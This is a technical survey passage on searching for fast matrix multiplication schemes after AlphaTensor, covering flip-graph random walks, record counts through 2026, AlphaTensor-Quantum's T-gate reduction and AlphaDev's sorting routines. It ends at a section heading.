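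*Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication*, by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), measures this effect with a *growth factor* γ. For a scheme based on 2×2 blocks, the worst-case error bound grows as n^(log₂ γ), and Strassen's scheme has a γ of 12. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) cites a proof that any method meeting the strictest accuracy standard needs on the order of n³ operations, so no fast method can meet it. The paper also reports that a simple Strassen program failed the test for that standard.

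Many applications do not need that standard. Grey Ballard argued in *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication* (2015) that the loss is not prohibitive in typical uses. Ballard, who also refereed the AlphaTensor paper, told Mackenzie that users "worry more than they should", because deep learning already tolerates errors in its data and training. The error also varies between equivalent schemes. Dumas and colleagues used changes of basis to find a more accurate seven-product scheme for 2×2 matrices, with a growth factor within 2.6% of the best possible by their measure.

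Hoos complained that DeepMind had barely considered numerical stability, which played no part in AlphaTensor's reward. On one standard measure, where lower is better, Strassen's scheme applied twice has a stability factor of 144. AlphaTensor's 49-product schemes range from 136 to 1,046, so a user who picked one at random could do much worse than Strassen. The objection does not apply to the 47-product scheme, because it works modulo 2, where there is no rounding.

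**Additions and memory traffic.** One level of Strassen's scheme needs fewer total operations than the ordinary method for matrices as small as 16×16. Yet *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists earlier CPU and GPU programs that became faster only at sizes between about 900 and 20,000. It attributes the gap to the extra work of reading, computing and storing intermediate matrices. The additions take little computation, but sending their results to the chip's main memory and back can cancel the whole gain.

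Better programs can avoid much of this. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) mentions GPU versions of Strassen that need no more main memory than ordinary multiplication. Zhu and colleagues went further with FalconGEMM, which generates code for many schemes, including AlphaTensor's, and merges their steps so that fewer intermediate results leave the chip. It estimates in advance which scheme suits a given matrix shape, and uses ordinary multiplication if none does. On two GPUs and several CPUs, it beat the standard libraries by 7.6–17.9% and other implementations of fast schemes by 12.4–55.6%. It also sped up the stage in which large AI models process their input by 11–18%. The overall figures do not separate the contribution of AlphaTensor's schemes from that of better code, but they are evidence against the claim that such schemes cannot save time on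 modern hardware.

Ballard told Mackenzie that fast schemes are also rare in practice because the benchmarks that rank supercomputers forbid them, so programmers put their effort into the ordinary method. The benchmarks are meant to compare machines, not algorithms. In 2023 Ballard knew of nobody who had implemented AlphaTensor's schemes. FalconGEMM shows that this had changed by 2026, at least in research.

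### Other operations

The same kind of tensor can describe any operation that multiplies entries of one list by entries of another and adds up the results. Fawzi and colleagues tried two such operations and a different notion of rank.

The first operation multiplies a vector b by a *skew-symmetric* matrix A, in which aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ and the diagonal is zero. The best known method took about n² multiplications. AlphaTensor found shorter schemes for n from 3 to 6, and the researchers noticed a pattern that they could extend to every n. It rests on the fact that aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ) equals aⱼᵢ(bᵢ − bⱼ), so one product serves two rows of the answer:

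1. For each pair i < j, compute wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(bⱼ − bᵢ).
2. For each i, add up column i of A and multiply the sum by bᵢ. Call the result qᵢ.
3. Output i is the sum of all the w's that involve i, minus qᵢ.

That takes n(n − 1)/2 + n products. One of these is unnecessary, because the w's and the q's have the same total, so the last w follows from the others by subtraction. This leaves (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 products, or 54 for n = 10. For large n this is about half the previous count, and no method can do substantially better, because A has n(n − 1)/2 independent entries.

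This is arguably AlphaTensor's most instructive result, because it led to a general method that people can understand. Quanta Magazine notes that the system cannot explain its choices, which makes it hard for researchers to learn from. Here, though, they could compare the many solutions AlphaTensor had found for small matrices, all using equally few multiplications. They picked out those with a visible structure, guessed the general rule and proved it.

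The second operation is *circular convolution*, which combines two lists of n numbers. It multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other and adds each product to the output entry whose position is the sum of the two entries' positions, wrapping around at n. Doing this directly takes n² multiplications. The discrete Fourier transform, widely used in mathematics and engineering, reduces the number to n.

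Fawzi and colleagues tested AlphaTensor's search on a problem whose answer was already known, using arithmetic modulo 17 and lists of length n = 2, 4 and 8. Each time, AlphaTensor found an algorithm that used n products, the fewest possible. For n = 4, the weights were 1, 4, 16 and 13, the successive powers of 4 modulo 17. After reordering the products, the researchers recognised the Fourier transform. The test was hard because there were about 10²⁹ possible moves for n = 8.

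Fawzi and colleagues made several changes to AlphaTensor for this task. The system chose each product in three separate moves, one for each list of weights. The network received all the multiples of every cell modulo 17 as extra input, because 16 and 1 look far apart but are both one step from 0 in that arithmetic. They also changed the value head, the demonstrations and the rewards, dropped the signed permutations, and trained a separate system for each length.

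The last test concerned *border rank*, the smallest number of rank-one terms whose sum can come arbitrarily close to a tensor. For example, the 2×2×2 array with ones at (1,1,2), (1,2,1) and (2,1,1) and zeros elsewhere has rank 3, but two terms can approximate it. Subtracting the rank-one term with u = v = w = (1, 0) from the one with u = v = w = (1, ε) and dividing by ε gives an array with ones in the right three cells. Its only errors are ε and ε², which vanish as ε shrinks to zero.

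For this game, the allowed weights were 51 expressions such as 1 + ε and ε⁻², and a game ended once everything left on the board would go to zero as ε did. Fawzi and colleagues also had to change the penalty for unfinished games, the network's input, the demonstrations and the list of legal moves. AlphaTensor then found the known border ranks of three small tensors: 2 for the example above, 5 for a 2×2 matrix multiplication tensor with one of its ones removed, and 10 for the 2×2×3 format, where an exact scheme needs 11. They intended this as a demonstration of flexibility and claimed no new result.

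In every experiment, people chose the allowed weights before the search began. The 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices published in 2026, for example, includes fractional weights, which were not allowed, so AlphaTensor could not have found it, however long it trained. Fawzi and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that a future version could also search for the set of allowed weights.

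## October 2022 to 2026: random walks without learning take the records

AlphaTensor's record of 96 products for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 lasted about a week. In October 2022 Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, of Johannes Kepler University in Linz, published a 95-product scheme in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story*. The letters before "Algorithm" are the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.

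Kauers and Moosbauer altered AlphaTensor's 96-product scheme in small steps that kept it correct, until they reached a version with a product they could remove. Starting from the ordinary 64-product method for 4×4 matrices, they used the same approach to reach a 47-product scheme modulo 2, which matches AlphaTensor's count but is not equivalent to its scheme. Their search used no neural network and no training.

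### Flips and reductions

The method, which Kauers and Moosbauer explained in full that December, rests on one identity. Write a ⊗ b ⊗ c for the rank-one term built from the vectors a, b and c. If two terms of a scheme share a factor, then

a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c).

The first term on the right contains an extra a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c, and the second term subtracts it again. Replacing the left side with the right is called a *flip*. The shared factor can also be in the second or third position. Here is a flip of two products from the ordinary 2×2 method:

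| Before | After |
|---|---|
| a₁₁b₁₁, added to c₁₁ | a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), added to c₁₁ |
| a₁₁b₁₂, added to c₁₂ | a₁₁b₁₂, added to c₁₂ and subtracted from c₁₁ |

The outputs are the same and there are still two products. But the flip has created a new factor, b₁₁ + b₁₂, which may match a factor elsewhere in the scheme and make other flips possible.

A *reduction* removes a product. In the simplest case, two terms share two factors, which means the scheme computes the same product twice. The terms can be merged because a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ b ⊗ (c + c′). A reduction is also possible if a scheme contains a₁₁b₁₁, a₁₁b₁₂ and a₁₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂), because the third product is the sum of the other two.

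The *flip graph* of a format has a point for every correct scheme, with equivalent schemes counted as one, and a link for every flip or reduction. The search is a random walk through it:

1. Start from any correct scheme, such as the ordinary method.
2. If the scheme allows a reduction, or would after one flip, make the reduction and stop.
3. Otherwise, make a random flip.
4. Go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of steps.

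Each reduction lowers the count by one, and the next walk starts from the improved scheme.

For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, the part of the graph that contains the ordinary method has only 272 points. Strassen's scheme is seven flips and one reduction away from the ordinary method. For 3×3 matrices the graph is far too large to map. Kauers and Moosbauer found nearly 600,000 schemes at distance four from the ordinary method, and none allowed a reduction. But more than 95% of their random walks got down to Laderman's 23 products within ten million steps. Their program could take 100 million steps in minutes, using almost no memory. The logic solvers of 2011 had needed a few days to find one scheme with 23 products.

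### Why walking is easier than playing

Every state in the flip graph is a complete and correct scheme, whereas a TensorGame player has one only after reducing the tensor to zero. A flip replaces terms of the scheme with others that have the same sum, so all the Brent equations still hold after each step and the walk can stop at any point.

The walk also has far fewer possible moves than AlphaTensor's game, which has about 280 trillion for 4×4 matrices modulo 2. In the ordinary 4×4 method, each of A's 16 entries appears in four products, which gives 96 pairs of products with the same left-hand factor. Another 96 pairs share an entry of B, and another 96 share an output. Each of these 288 pairs allows two flips modulo 2, so the walk has 576 possible moves from this starting point.

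AlphaTensor needed a network to judge which boards were promising, but the walk treats all 50-product schemes alike. It relies on speed, since a flip modulo 2 changes only a few short strings of bits. Kauers and Moosbauer worked modulo 2 because that arithmetic has fewer possible factors, so two products are more likely to share one.

TensorGame's one advantage is that it does not require a correct scheme to start from. This hardly matters for matrix multiplication, because the ordinary method always provides one.

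### The first results, and a stronger test for lifting

For larger formats, Kauers and Moosbauer kept a pool of 20,000 schemes with the same number of products and started walks from random members. When they had 20,000 schemes with one product fewer, those became the new pool. Starting from the ordinary method, they matched the best known count for every format with dimensions up to 5 except 5×5×5. For 4×4×5 modulo 2, they reached 60 products, three fewer than AlphaTensor.

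For 5×5 matrices, the same procedure got stuck at 97 products, one more than AlphaTensor had found. When the walk started from AlphaTensor's scheme instead, it reached 95 within seconds. The starting point therefore mattered, and AlphaTensor's was the best available for this format.

All these schemes were valid only modulo 2 at first. Kauers and Moosbauer lifted them with *Hensel lifting*, which can also find lifts with larger weights, a case DeepMind's search for signs had not ruled out. The method writes each weight as x + 2y, where x is the known 0 or 1 and y is an unknown 0 or 1. In the Brent equations modulo 4, any term with two y's is a multiple of 4 and disappears. The equations for the y's are therefore linear, so they are easy to solve. If they have no solution, the scheme has no lift to whole numbers of any size. If they have one, the method continues modulo 8, 16 and so on, then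 looks for whole numbers or fractions that fit and checks them exactly.

None of their more than 100,000 schemes with 47 products for 4×4 matrices, or their more than 30,000 schemes with 95 products for 5×5, could be lifted even to arithmetic modulo 4. They did lift a 97-product scheme for 5×5 matrices and some 62-product schemes for 4×4×5. The 97-product scheme beat the 98 products of Sedoglavic and Smirnov's *The tensor rank of 5×5 matrices multiplication is bounded by 98* (2021), a count AlphaTensor had only matched in ordinary arithmetic. The 62-product schemes beat AlphaTensor's 63.

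### Getting out of dead ends

A walk that only flips and reduces can never increase the number of products, so it can get trapped. Modulo 2, no flip leads from Laderman's scheme to a different one, which fits with Heule, Kauers and Seidl's failure to find others near it in 2019. Walks from the ordinary 3×3 method reached 64,061 different schemes with 23 products. These schemes form 584 groups, and no sequence of flips connects one group to another. The walks still missed some of the schemes that the logic solvers had found.

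In December 2023 Yamato Arai, Yuma Ichikawa and Koji Hukushima added a move that deliberately makes the scheme worse. A *plus transition* takes two terms that need not share anything and replaces them with three:

a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a′ ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = (a − a′) ⊗ b ⊗ c + a′ ⊗ b ⊗ (c + c′) + a′ ⊗ (b′ − b) ⊗ c′.

The count rises by one, but the walk can now reach schemes it couldn't reach before, and later reductions may lower the count by more than one.

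Their second idea was to build each starting point from a good scheme for a smaller format. They began with 2×2×2, added one row or column at a time using ordinary multiplication, and searched after each addition until they reached 5×5×5. Isaac Wood's *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) credits the two ideas with drastically reducing computation time. The ideas led to a scheme with 94 products for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, this time without starting from AlphaTensor's scheme.

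Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F₂*, proved that flips and plus transitions alone can turn any scheme for square matrices modulo 2 into any other. (Arai and colleagues had a similar theorem that also used reductions, but Medley and colleagues found a gap in its proof.) The argument uses the fact that two identical products cancel modulo 2:

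1. The moves can insert any product into a scheme twice. Insert every product of the target scheme twice.
2. The original scheme and one copy of the target compute the same thing, so together they add up to zero.
3. Break those products into terms that each fill a single cell. These cancel in pairs, and one copy of the target remains.

So every scheme modulo 2 can be reached in principle, but the theorem doesn't limit how long a search might take. Between two 47-product schemes, this route passes through schemes with at least 141 products, so no sensible search would follow it.

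### Walking only through symmetric schemes

Strassen's scheme is highly symmetric. Cycling the roles of A, B and the transposed output leaves m₁ unchanged and permutes the other six products. Reversing the order of the rows and columns of every matrix also permutes the products. Together, these operations can turn any of m₂ to m₇ into any other.

In *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, Moosbauer and Poole (2025) searched only among schemes with this kind of symmetry. Each move changes a group of three or six products at once, which makes the search space much smaller.

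The ordinary method is a poor starting point here, because the symmetry leaves some of its products unchanged and the group moves never change them. Moosbauer and Poole replace those products with a few fixed ones and add corrections. For 2×2 matrices, the fixed product is Strassen's m₁. Six more products supply the missing terms and another six correct the errors, for a total of 13, compared with eight in the ordinary method. After a single flip, the two groups of six share two factors, and a reduction merges them, leaving the seven products of Strassen's scheme.

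| Format | Products at the start | Products at the end | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5×5 | 135 | 93 | a few minutes on a laptop |
| 6×6×6 | 231 | 153 | half an hour on 160 processor cores |

The previous record for 6×6 matrices was 160, from four copies of Smirnov's 40-product scheme for 3×3×6.

Every symmetric scheme that Moosbauer and Poole found could be lifted to integer coefficients, although many earlier flip-graph schemes could not. Their scheme for 5×5 matrices, which uses 93 multiplications, therefore works in any arithmetic. AlphaTensor's scheme for ordinary numbers used 98.

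Restricting the search to symmetric schemes can make it miss better ones. For 4×4 matrices, the symmetric search never got below 49 products, although schemes with 47 exist. Moosbauer and Poole also say they found good starting points mostly by trial and error. For 6×6 matrices, they first reached 157 products from a different starting point. They then noticed a pattern in the results that let them replace seven products with three, and used the new fixed products as a better starting point.

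Neither record beats Strassen for large matrices. A 5×5 scheme would need 91 or fewer products to do so. The 6×6 scheme uses 153 products, just above the 152.95 that corresponds to Strassen's rate.

### Moving between formats

Kauers and Wood (2025), in *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms*, used the two new schemes as starting points for neighbouring formats. To reach 5×6×7, for example, they took a 130-product scheme for 5×6×6 and computed the extra column in the ordinary way, which added 30 products. A random walk then reduced the total from 160 to 150. Starting from 5×5×7 instead led to a scheme with 152. They could also get a scheme for a smaller format by setting a row or column to zero.

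They improved ten of the 13 formats they tried, some by a wide margin. The number of products fell from 116 to 110 for 5×5×6 and from 159 to 150 for 5×6×7. Each step between formats took about a day on a machine with 100 cores. Later in 2025, Kauers and Wood developed the idea further in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, which gives better counts for about thirty formats. A *meta flip graph* joins the flip graphs of different formats, so changing the format becomes another move.

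In *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025), Perminov adapted this search to *ternary* weights (−1, 0 and 1 in ordinary arithmetic) and ran it on graphics processors. Ternary schemes need no lifting, and they suit hardware because they avoid multiplying by fixed weights.

*Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (Perminov, 2026) reported the largest batch of records, with fewer multiplications for 207 of the 680 formats with dimensions from 2 to 16. The searches ran on a laptop and a desktop computer for several days to two weeks at a time. Only about a tenth of the improvements came directly from random walks, while most came from a better way of nesting one scheme in another, which uses the same shared factors as a flip.

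In ordinary nesting, a 20-product scheme for 2×3×4 and a 14-product scheme for 2×4×2 give 20 × 14 = 280 products for 4×12×8. But Perminov's 20-product scheme has four pairs of products, each pair sharing a left-hand factor. Each pair multiplies one block by two others, which can be placed side by side as a single wider matrix. The pair then becomes one 2×4×4 multiplication, which takes 26 products instead of 2 × 14 = 28. The other 12 products still take 14 each, so the total is 12 × 14 + 4 × 26 = 272.

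A scheme with more products but more shared factors can therefore be a better building block than the scheme with the fewest known products for its format. Perminov used a 123-product scheme for 3×4×13 as a building block, although the best known scheme has 117. For 9×9 matrices, the number of products fell to 486, from the 498 that DeepMind had reached by combining schemes in 2022.

Perminov now counts 52 formats with schemes that beat Strassen's on large matrices. One of these schemes, for format 9×10×12, uses 668 products, which gives an exponent of 2.794. Smirnov's much smaller scheme from 2013 is still better, with an exponent of 2.7743.

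Like AlphaTensor, walks modulo 2 cannot find schemes that need halves. Walks modulo 3 can, because 2 × 2 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so 2 acts as one half. Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta searched modulo 3 in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025), which deals with matrices that have a known pattern, such as symmetry. They found schemes with halves that lift to ordinary fractions and use fewer products than their best results modulo 2. Perminov reports that the work improved 13 of the 15 structured formats it considered.

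### A billion steps per second

Medley and colleagues made the walk faster. Earlier programs looked up shared factors in large tables, a method poorly suited to graphics processors. Theirs uses a built-in instruction that compares values held by 32 parallel threads at once. On one Nvidia H200, it takes over a billion steps per second for sizes up to 7×7. At 7×7, that is about 380 times as many as Perminov's program takes.

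The program started from the ordinary 64-product method for 4×4 matrices and reached 47 products modulo 2 in all ten test runs, taking 78 seconds on average. Adding a move that looks for reductions among up to five products at once cut the average to 40 seconds. AlphaTensor's training run took about a week and used 1,600 actors.

The comparison somewhat favors the random walk, because the H200 is a newer chip, and Medley and colleagues knew that 47 was possible and tuned their program for each size. One setting controls how persistently the program looks for a flip before it tries a plus transition. With the lowest value they tried, no run reached 47. But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between a week on a large cluster and a minute on one chip.

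Speed alone was not enough for larger matrices. Five-minute runs from the ordinary 5×5 method ended at about 108 products on average, far above 93. The program did set a record for 7×7 matrices modulo 2, reducing the number of products from 248 to 245, but it did so in a longer unattended run that kept restarting from the best schemes found so far. Medley and colleagues did not record how long that run lasted.

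### Fewer additions for 3×3

Tomar proved that 3×3 matrices cannot be multiplied with 22 products, either modulo 2 or with whole-number weights, so only the number of additions can still be improved in those cases. Schemes with 23 products differ widely in how many additions they need. A search can look for products that use similar sums, then compute the shared parts once. If one product needs b₁₁ + b₁₂ and another needs b₁₁ + b₁₂ + b₁₃, the second sum takes only one more addition.

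Stapleton's 2025 scheme, found with small neural networks, uses 60 additions. A later scheme uses 58, and Sun's 2026 scheme uses 56. Like Strassen's scheme, all three are useful only when the matrix entries are blocks.

A 23-product scheme with s additions, applied recursively through k levels, takes 23ᵏ multiplications and s(23ᵏ − 9ᵏ)/14 additions. For large k the total is close to (1 + s/14) · 23ᵏ. Cutting s from 60 to 56 lowers the constant factor from 5.29 to 5, which saves about 5% of all operations but doesn't change the exponent.

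### The records in 2026

| Format and arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Best known | Source of the best count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3×3, whole numbers | 23 | 23 | 23 | Laderman, by hand |
| 3×4×5, whole numbers | 48 | 47 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 4×4×4, modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 | AlphaTensor, later matched by random walks |
| 4×4×4, with fractions | 49 | 49 | 48 | programs written by language models |
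| 4×4×5, modulo 2 | 64 | 63 | 60 | random walk |
| 4×5×5, modulo 2 | 80 | 76 | 73 | random walk |
| 4×5×5, whole numbers | 80 | 76 | 76 | AlphaTensor |
| 5×5×5, modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 93 | symmetric random walk |
| 5×5×5, whole numbers | 98 | 98 | 93 | symmetric random walk |
| 6×6×6, whole numbers | 160 | not tried | 153 | symmetric random walk |
| 7×7×7, modulo 2 | 250 | not tried | 245 | random walk on a graphics processor |

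Some of AlphaTensor's records have held. Université de Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of a catalogue that Alexandre Sedoglavic maintains, credits the 76-product scheme for 4×5×5 to DeepMind. Kauers and Wood tried to beat it in 2025. They found schemes with 74 and 75 products modulo 2, but none of these could be lifted. The best scheme that could be lifted had 76 products.

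### Whether learning was needed

DeepMind's ablations did not settle whether the search for small schemes needed learning at all. Random walks on flip graphs show that learning was not needed for AlphaTensor's best-known result, 47 products for 4×4 matrices modulo 2, because a walk can reach that count from the ordinary method. For 5×5 matrices, walks that did not use AlphaTensor's schemes later beat its count by three products modulo 2 and by five in ordinary arithmetic.

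It is harder to say whether anyone would have run these searches without AlphaTensor. Kauers had been looking for 3×3 schemes since at least 2019, so the expertise already existed. But he and Moosbauer presented their 95-product scheme as a response to DeepMind's paper, and they found it by starting from DeepMind's scheme.

AlphaTensor also showed that 47 products were possible modulo 2, which gave people a good reason to keep searching with random walks. A random walk gives no hint of how few products it can reach, and one stuck at 49 looks the same whether or not 47 is possible.

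Flip graphs can be used beyond matrix multiplication because the flip identity holds for any tensor. A 2025 paper listed in the bibliography of the Université de Lille catalogue applies them to multiplying polynomials. The method needs a correct solution to start from and small changes that keep it correct. AlphaTensor could also use an algorithm's running time on a chip as its reward, whereas these walks are guided only by the number of products.

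## 2023 to 2025: why each new problem needed a new system

Fawzi and colleagues expected AlphaTensor to be useful well beyond matrix multiplication. They suggested using it to find algorithms that use less energy or lose less accuracy, and to work on related problems such as splitting a matrix into factors without negative entries. DeepMind applied the approach to short sorting routines in 2023 and to quantum circuits in 2024, but had to build and train a new system each time.

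New systems kept more of AlphaTensor's design when their problems were closer to matrix multiplication. Tensors can also describe quantum circuits, so the system for that problem kept most of the original design. The system for sorting kept little except the learning method, because sorting has nothing to do with tensors.

### Another tensor: quantum circuits

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits, and changes it with a sequence of operations called gates. One of these, the *T gate*, takes about a hundred times the resources of a common two-qubit gate, the CNOT, to run reliably. Circuit designers therefore want to use as few T gates as possible.

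By 2019, researchers in quantum computing had shown that minimizing the number of T gates in a circuit is a tensor rank problem. A circuit of CNOT and T gates on N qubits corresponds to an N×N×N array of zeros and ones. Each T gate has a list u of N zeros and ones, and adds uᵢuⱼuₖ to every cell (i, j, k), modulo 2. Any other set of lists with the same total gives an equivalent circuit, apart from gates that are easier to implement. Each T gate is thus a rank-one term whose three vectors are equal, and the shortest sum that produces the array gives the fewest T gates.

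The *Toffoli gate*, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1, is a small example. Leaving aside Clifford gates, which are easier to implement, it corresponds to a 3×3×3 array with a 1 in the six cells whose coordinates all differ. The seven nonzero lists of three bits together produce this array. Four of them contribute to a cell such as (1,1,1), two to a cell such as (1,1,2) and one to (1,2,3). Only an odd number leaves a 1 modulo 2, so the lists add up to the correct array, and the gate takes seven T gates, one for each list.

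Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, built AlphaTensor-Quantum to play TensorGame on such arrays. It has the same sampled tree search, the same reward of −1 per move, 5 million synthetic demonstrations and random changes of basis. Other parts needed new work:

- **Moves.** A move is one list instead of three, which reduces the number of possible moves from 2³ᴺ to 2ᴺ. The largest circuit had 72 qubits, whereas AlphaTensor's largest board was 25 cells wide.
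- **Network.** The array is symmetric, so the network needs only one grid. After each attention layer, it mixes the grid with its mirror image. At 30 qubits, it runs about four times as fast as AlphaTensor's design and uses a third of the memory.
- **Reward.** With spare qubits, engineers can replace some groups of T gates with cheaper constructions called *gadgets*. A Toffoli gate then costs as much as two T gates instead of seven. If seven moves in a row form a Toffoli in a prescribed order, the game gives +4 for the seventh, which brings the total for all seven to −2.
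- **Training data.** About 90% of the demonstrations contain gadgets, so that the network learns to recognise them.

The researchers also had to prepare the circuits. The Hadamard gate, another common gate, does not fit the tensor description, so they replaced each one with an extra qubit and gates that need few resources. If the result had more than 60 qubits, they usually cut the circuit into pieces. Circuits for multiplication in finite fields, which matter in cryptography, were so hard that the team wrote a version of the game that completes a Toffoli automatically after any three independent moves. They trained the system separately for each application, such as addition or multiplication, with an average of 3,600 actors per run.

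AlphaTensor-Quantum's best results were circuits for multiplication in finite fields. The obvious method uses m² Toffoli gates for a field with 2ᵐ elements. AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits needed roughly m^1.58 for the sizes it tried, the same growth as Karatsuba's 1962 algorithm for ordinary computers. Ruiz and colleagues knew of no earlier quantum circuit for this task that grew more slowly than m². For addition, the system halved the number of T gates in a standard circuit, matching a technique that took human researchers more than a decade to find.

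Five months later, *Lower T-count with faster algorithms* (Vandaele, 2024) introduced FastTODD, a faster and better version of an existing hand-designed method that uses no learning. Without gadgets, FastTODD matched AlphaTensor-Quantum on 18 of the 26 standard circuits with results for both, beat it on seven and lost on one. Most FastTODD runs took no more than a few seconds. All seven wins were on circuits that Ruiz and colleagues had cut into pieces, so AlphaTensor-Quantum probably lost there more because of the cutting than because of any weakness in its search.

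These are the numbers of T gates for four circuits. For the last one, FastTODD started from a better circuit that Vandaele had designed by hand.

| Circuit | Best earlier method | AlphaTensor-Quantum | With gadgets | FastTODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 129 | 139 | 94 | 119 |
| Hamming-15 (low) | 75 | 73 | 34 | 77 |
| Mod-Adder-1024 | 798 | 762 | 500 | 575 |
| Multiplication, field of 2¹⁰ elements | 350 | 196 | 92 | 207 |

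AlphaTensor-Quantum still did better than FastTODD on multiplication for every field from 2⁴ to 2¹⁰ elements. Vandaele calls the two methods complementary. FastTODD improves the circuit it receives, whereas AlphaTensor-Quantum works only from the tensor and can produce a completely different circuit. Vandaele left gadgets out of the comparison because they can increase the total resources needed under some schemes for running T gates reliably.

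### Another kind of algorithm: sorting

Programs that sort long lists usually split them into short pieces and call a small routine for pieces of three to five numbers. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, which searched for better versions of these routines. It worked in *assembly code*, the individual instructions a processor carries out.

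In the game, called AssemblyGame, a player starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. An instruction can copy a number, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. The state consists of the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory and *registers* (its small, fast storage slots) after the program runs on a set of test inputs. The reward depends on how many outputs are correct and on either the program's length or its measured running time.

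One wrong instruction can ruin a whole program, so testing matters more than it did for AlphaTensor. But if a routine only compares and copies numbers, its behavior depends only on their order. Three numbers have only 13 possible orders, counting ties, so a routine that handles all 13 correctly is correct for any three numbers.

Six numbers can come in 4,683 orders, counting ties, and seven in 47,293, which made testing slow. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore proved that they needed to test only sequences of zeros and ones, 64 for six numbers and 128 for seven. Their theorem extends a classic result about *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order.

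Ullrich and Hack (2024) argue in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that this theorem does not apply when comparing and copying are separate instructions. A simple example supports them. A program could sort three numbers correctly and then swap the two smallest whenever the second is less than the third. With zeros and ones, the extra swap happens only for 0, 0, 1, where it changes nothing, but the program turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 1, 3. Testing only zeros and ones is therefore valid only for a restricted class of programs, and it takes an expert to know which. AlphaDev's routines for three to five numbers do not depend on this shortcut.

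The table gives the number of instructions in the shortest routines.

| Task | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sort 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |
| Decode a compressed whole number (VarInt) | 31 | 27 |

The standard routine computes the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. AlphaDev saved one instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B. For the routines that handle up to three, four or five numbers, it also searched directly for speed and reduced running time by 4–6%.

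DeepMind's engineers translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers into C++, and a widely used C++ library adopted them. Sorting five numbers became up to about 70% faster in most tests. Sorting four numbers also became 57–75% faster, even though AlphaDev's routine for four is no shorter than the human benchmark. So most of the gain probably came from replacing the library's old code with code that never branches, which ordinary sorting networks also provide. For lists of about 262,000 numbers, sorting ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, depending on the chip and the type of number.

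As with AlphaTensor, engineers supplied a lot by hand. They chose the available instructions and wrote six rules to exclude pointless or illegal moves, such as one requiring programs to use registers in a fixed order. They designed one network component for the program text and another for the register contents, and had the system predict correctness and speed separately. They also built a service that timed programs on up to 100 machines. For six to eight numbers, they replaced the component for program text with a different kind of network, switched from AlphaZero to MuZero, and added correct but inefficient programs as examples. These changes saved three, two and one instructions, respectively.

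### How soon simpler searches matched AlphaDev

DeepMind's AlphaDev paper contains the first simpler method to match AlphaDev, a random search that changes a program in small steps and tends to keep improvements. The search failed to find the best routines when it started from an empty program, but it matched AlphaDev for sorting three, four and five numbers, with less computation, when it started from a good human-written routine. Random walks on flip graphs have the same advantage because they start from a correct scheme.

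AlphaDev kept its lead on routines for lists of varying length. These routines contain branches, so a shorter program is often no faster, and timing every program it tried would have made the random search too slow. AlphaDev's network predicted running times, so the system had to measure fewer than 0.002% of its programs.

A month after publication, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, challenged the result for sorting three numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues had reported, based on an exhaustive search, that no program with fewer than 17 instructions exists. Neri presented one with 14 and another with 15. The 14-instruction program contains a loop and loads the same number from memory more than once, which AlphaDev's rules forbid. The 15-instruction program uses a lookup table and arithmetic instructions that were not available in the game for these routines. The exhaustive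 search may well be correct for programs the game allows, but it does not rule out shorter programs that a processor can run.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, which ran 6–29% faster than AlphaDev's routine in six tests. Recent compilers turn Neri's version into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine uses.

In 2024, Ullrich and Hack replaced learning with a systematic search and ran it on an ordinary notebook computer. They report that it finds routines about a hundred times as fast as AlphaDev did on its cluster. The method builds programs one instruction at a time and follows what each does to every possible order of the input at once:

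1. Choose a promising unfinished program. A good sign is that it has already reduced the number of different orders in the registers, which is six at the start for three numbers and one at the end.
2. Try adding each possible instruction.
3. Discard any program that has overwritten the last copy of one of the numbers, because it can never recover that number.
4. If two programs leave the same contents in the registers for every input, keep only one of them.

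For three numbers, this method finds every shortest routine, so one can time them all and use the fastest. For four numbers, Ullrich and Hack proved that a routine needs at least 20 instructions, plus eight to load and store the numbers. The human benchmark already had this minimum total of 28. AlphaDev had failed to shorten it because no shorter routine is possible with those instructions.

### What carries over, part by part

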